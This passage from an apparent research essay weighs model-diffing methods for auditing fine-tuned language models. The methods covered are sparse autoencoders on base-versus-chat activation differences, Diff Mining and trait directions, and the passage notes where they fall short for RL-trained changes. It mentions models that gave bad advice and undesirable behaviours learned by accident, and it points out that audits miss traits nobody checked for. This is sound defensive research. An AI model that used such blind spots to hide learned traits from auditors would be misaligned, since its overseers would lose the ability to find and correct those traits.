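Results for broad training are less impressive, and much of the evidence is individual examples. Jacob and Santiago trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents that accounted for differences between the two models' next-token probabilities, and found some linked to role-play, expressing uncertainty and recognising jailbreaks.

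One latent seemed to make the model avoid certain words. The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers. After an offer to help with any questions, the hybrid continued with "or concerns" 42% of the time. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. The finding is specific and causal, but the researchers describe their results as preliminary. For role-play and uncertainty, they chose prompts that would provoke the behaviour, which requires already suspecting it.

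For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, Diff Mining's top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". The style of the training text is recognisable from these words, but they don't show which problems the model learned to solve or whether it also learned anything undesirable.

An auditor checking for a particular trait can measure how far the drift points along a known direction for that trait, without translating the whole difference. Minder and colleagues cite work from 2025 that used directions for character traits to control those traits during fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues compared the latents from their bad-advice models with such directions. This measurement can support or weaken a suspicion, but it cannot reveal a trait that nobody thought to check.

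None of these results isolates a change made by RL, and such changes may be harder to interpret. In the mathematics models described earlier, RL left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged at 83% to 98% of positions. If the activations behave similarly, with a drift of length 1 at 2% of positions and none elsewhere, the average drift has a length of at most 0.02. ADL also uses only the first five tokens of a web page, so it could miss changes that occur at key steps of a solution.

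Truncation would face a different problem, because the RL updates measured earlier typically had a stable rank well above the 1 to 2 seen in AuditBench. Their strongest direction therefore holds a much smaller share of the change. Amplifying that direction can restore much of the gain in mathematics, but nobody has shown that it would also bring out a behavior the model learned by accident.
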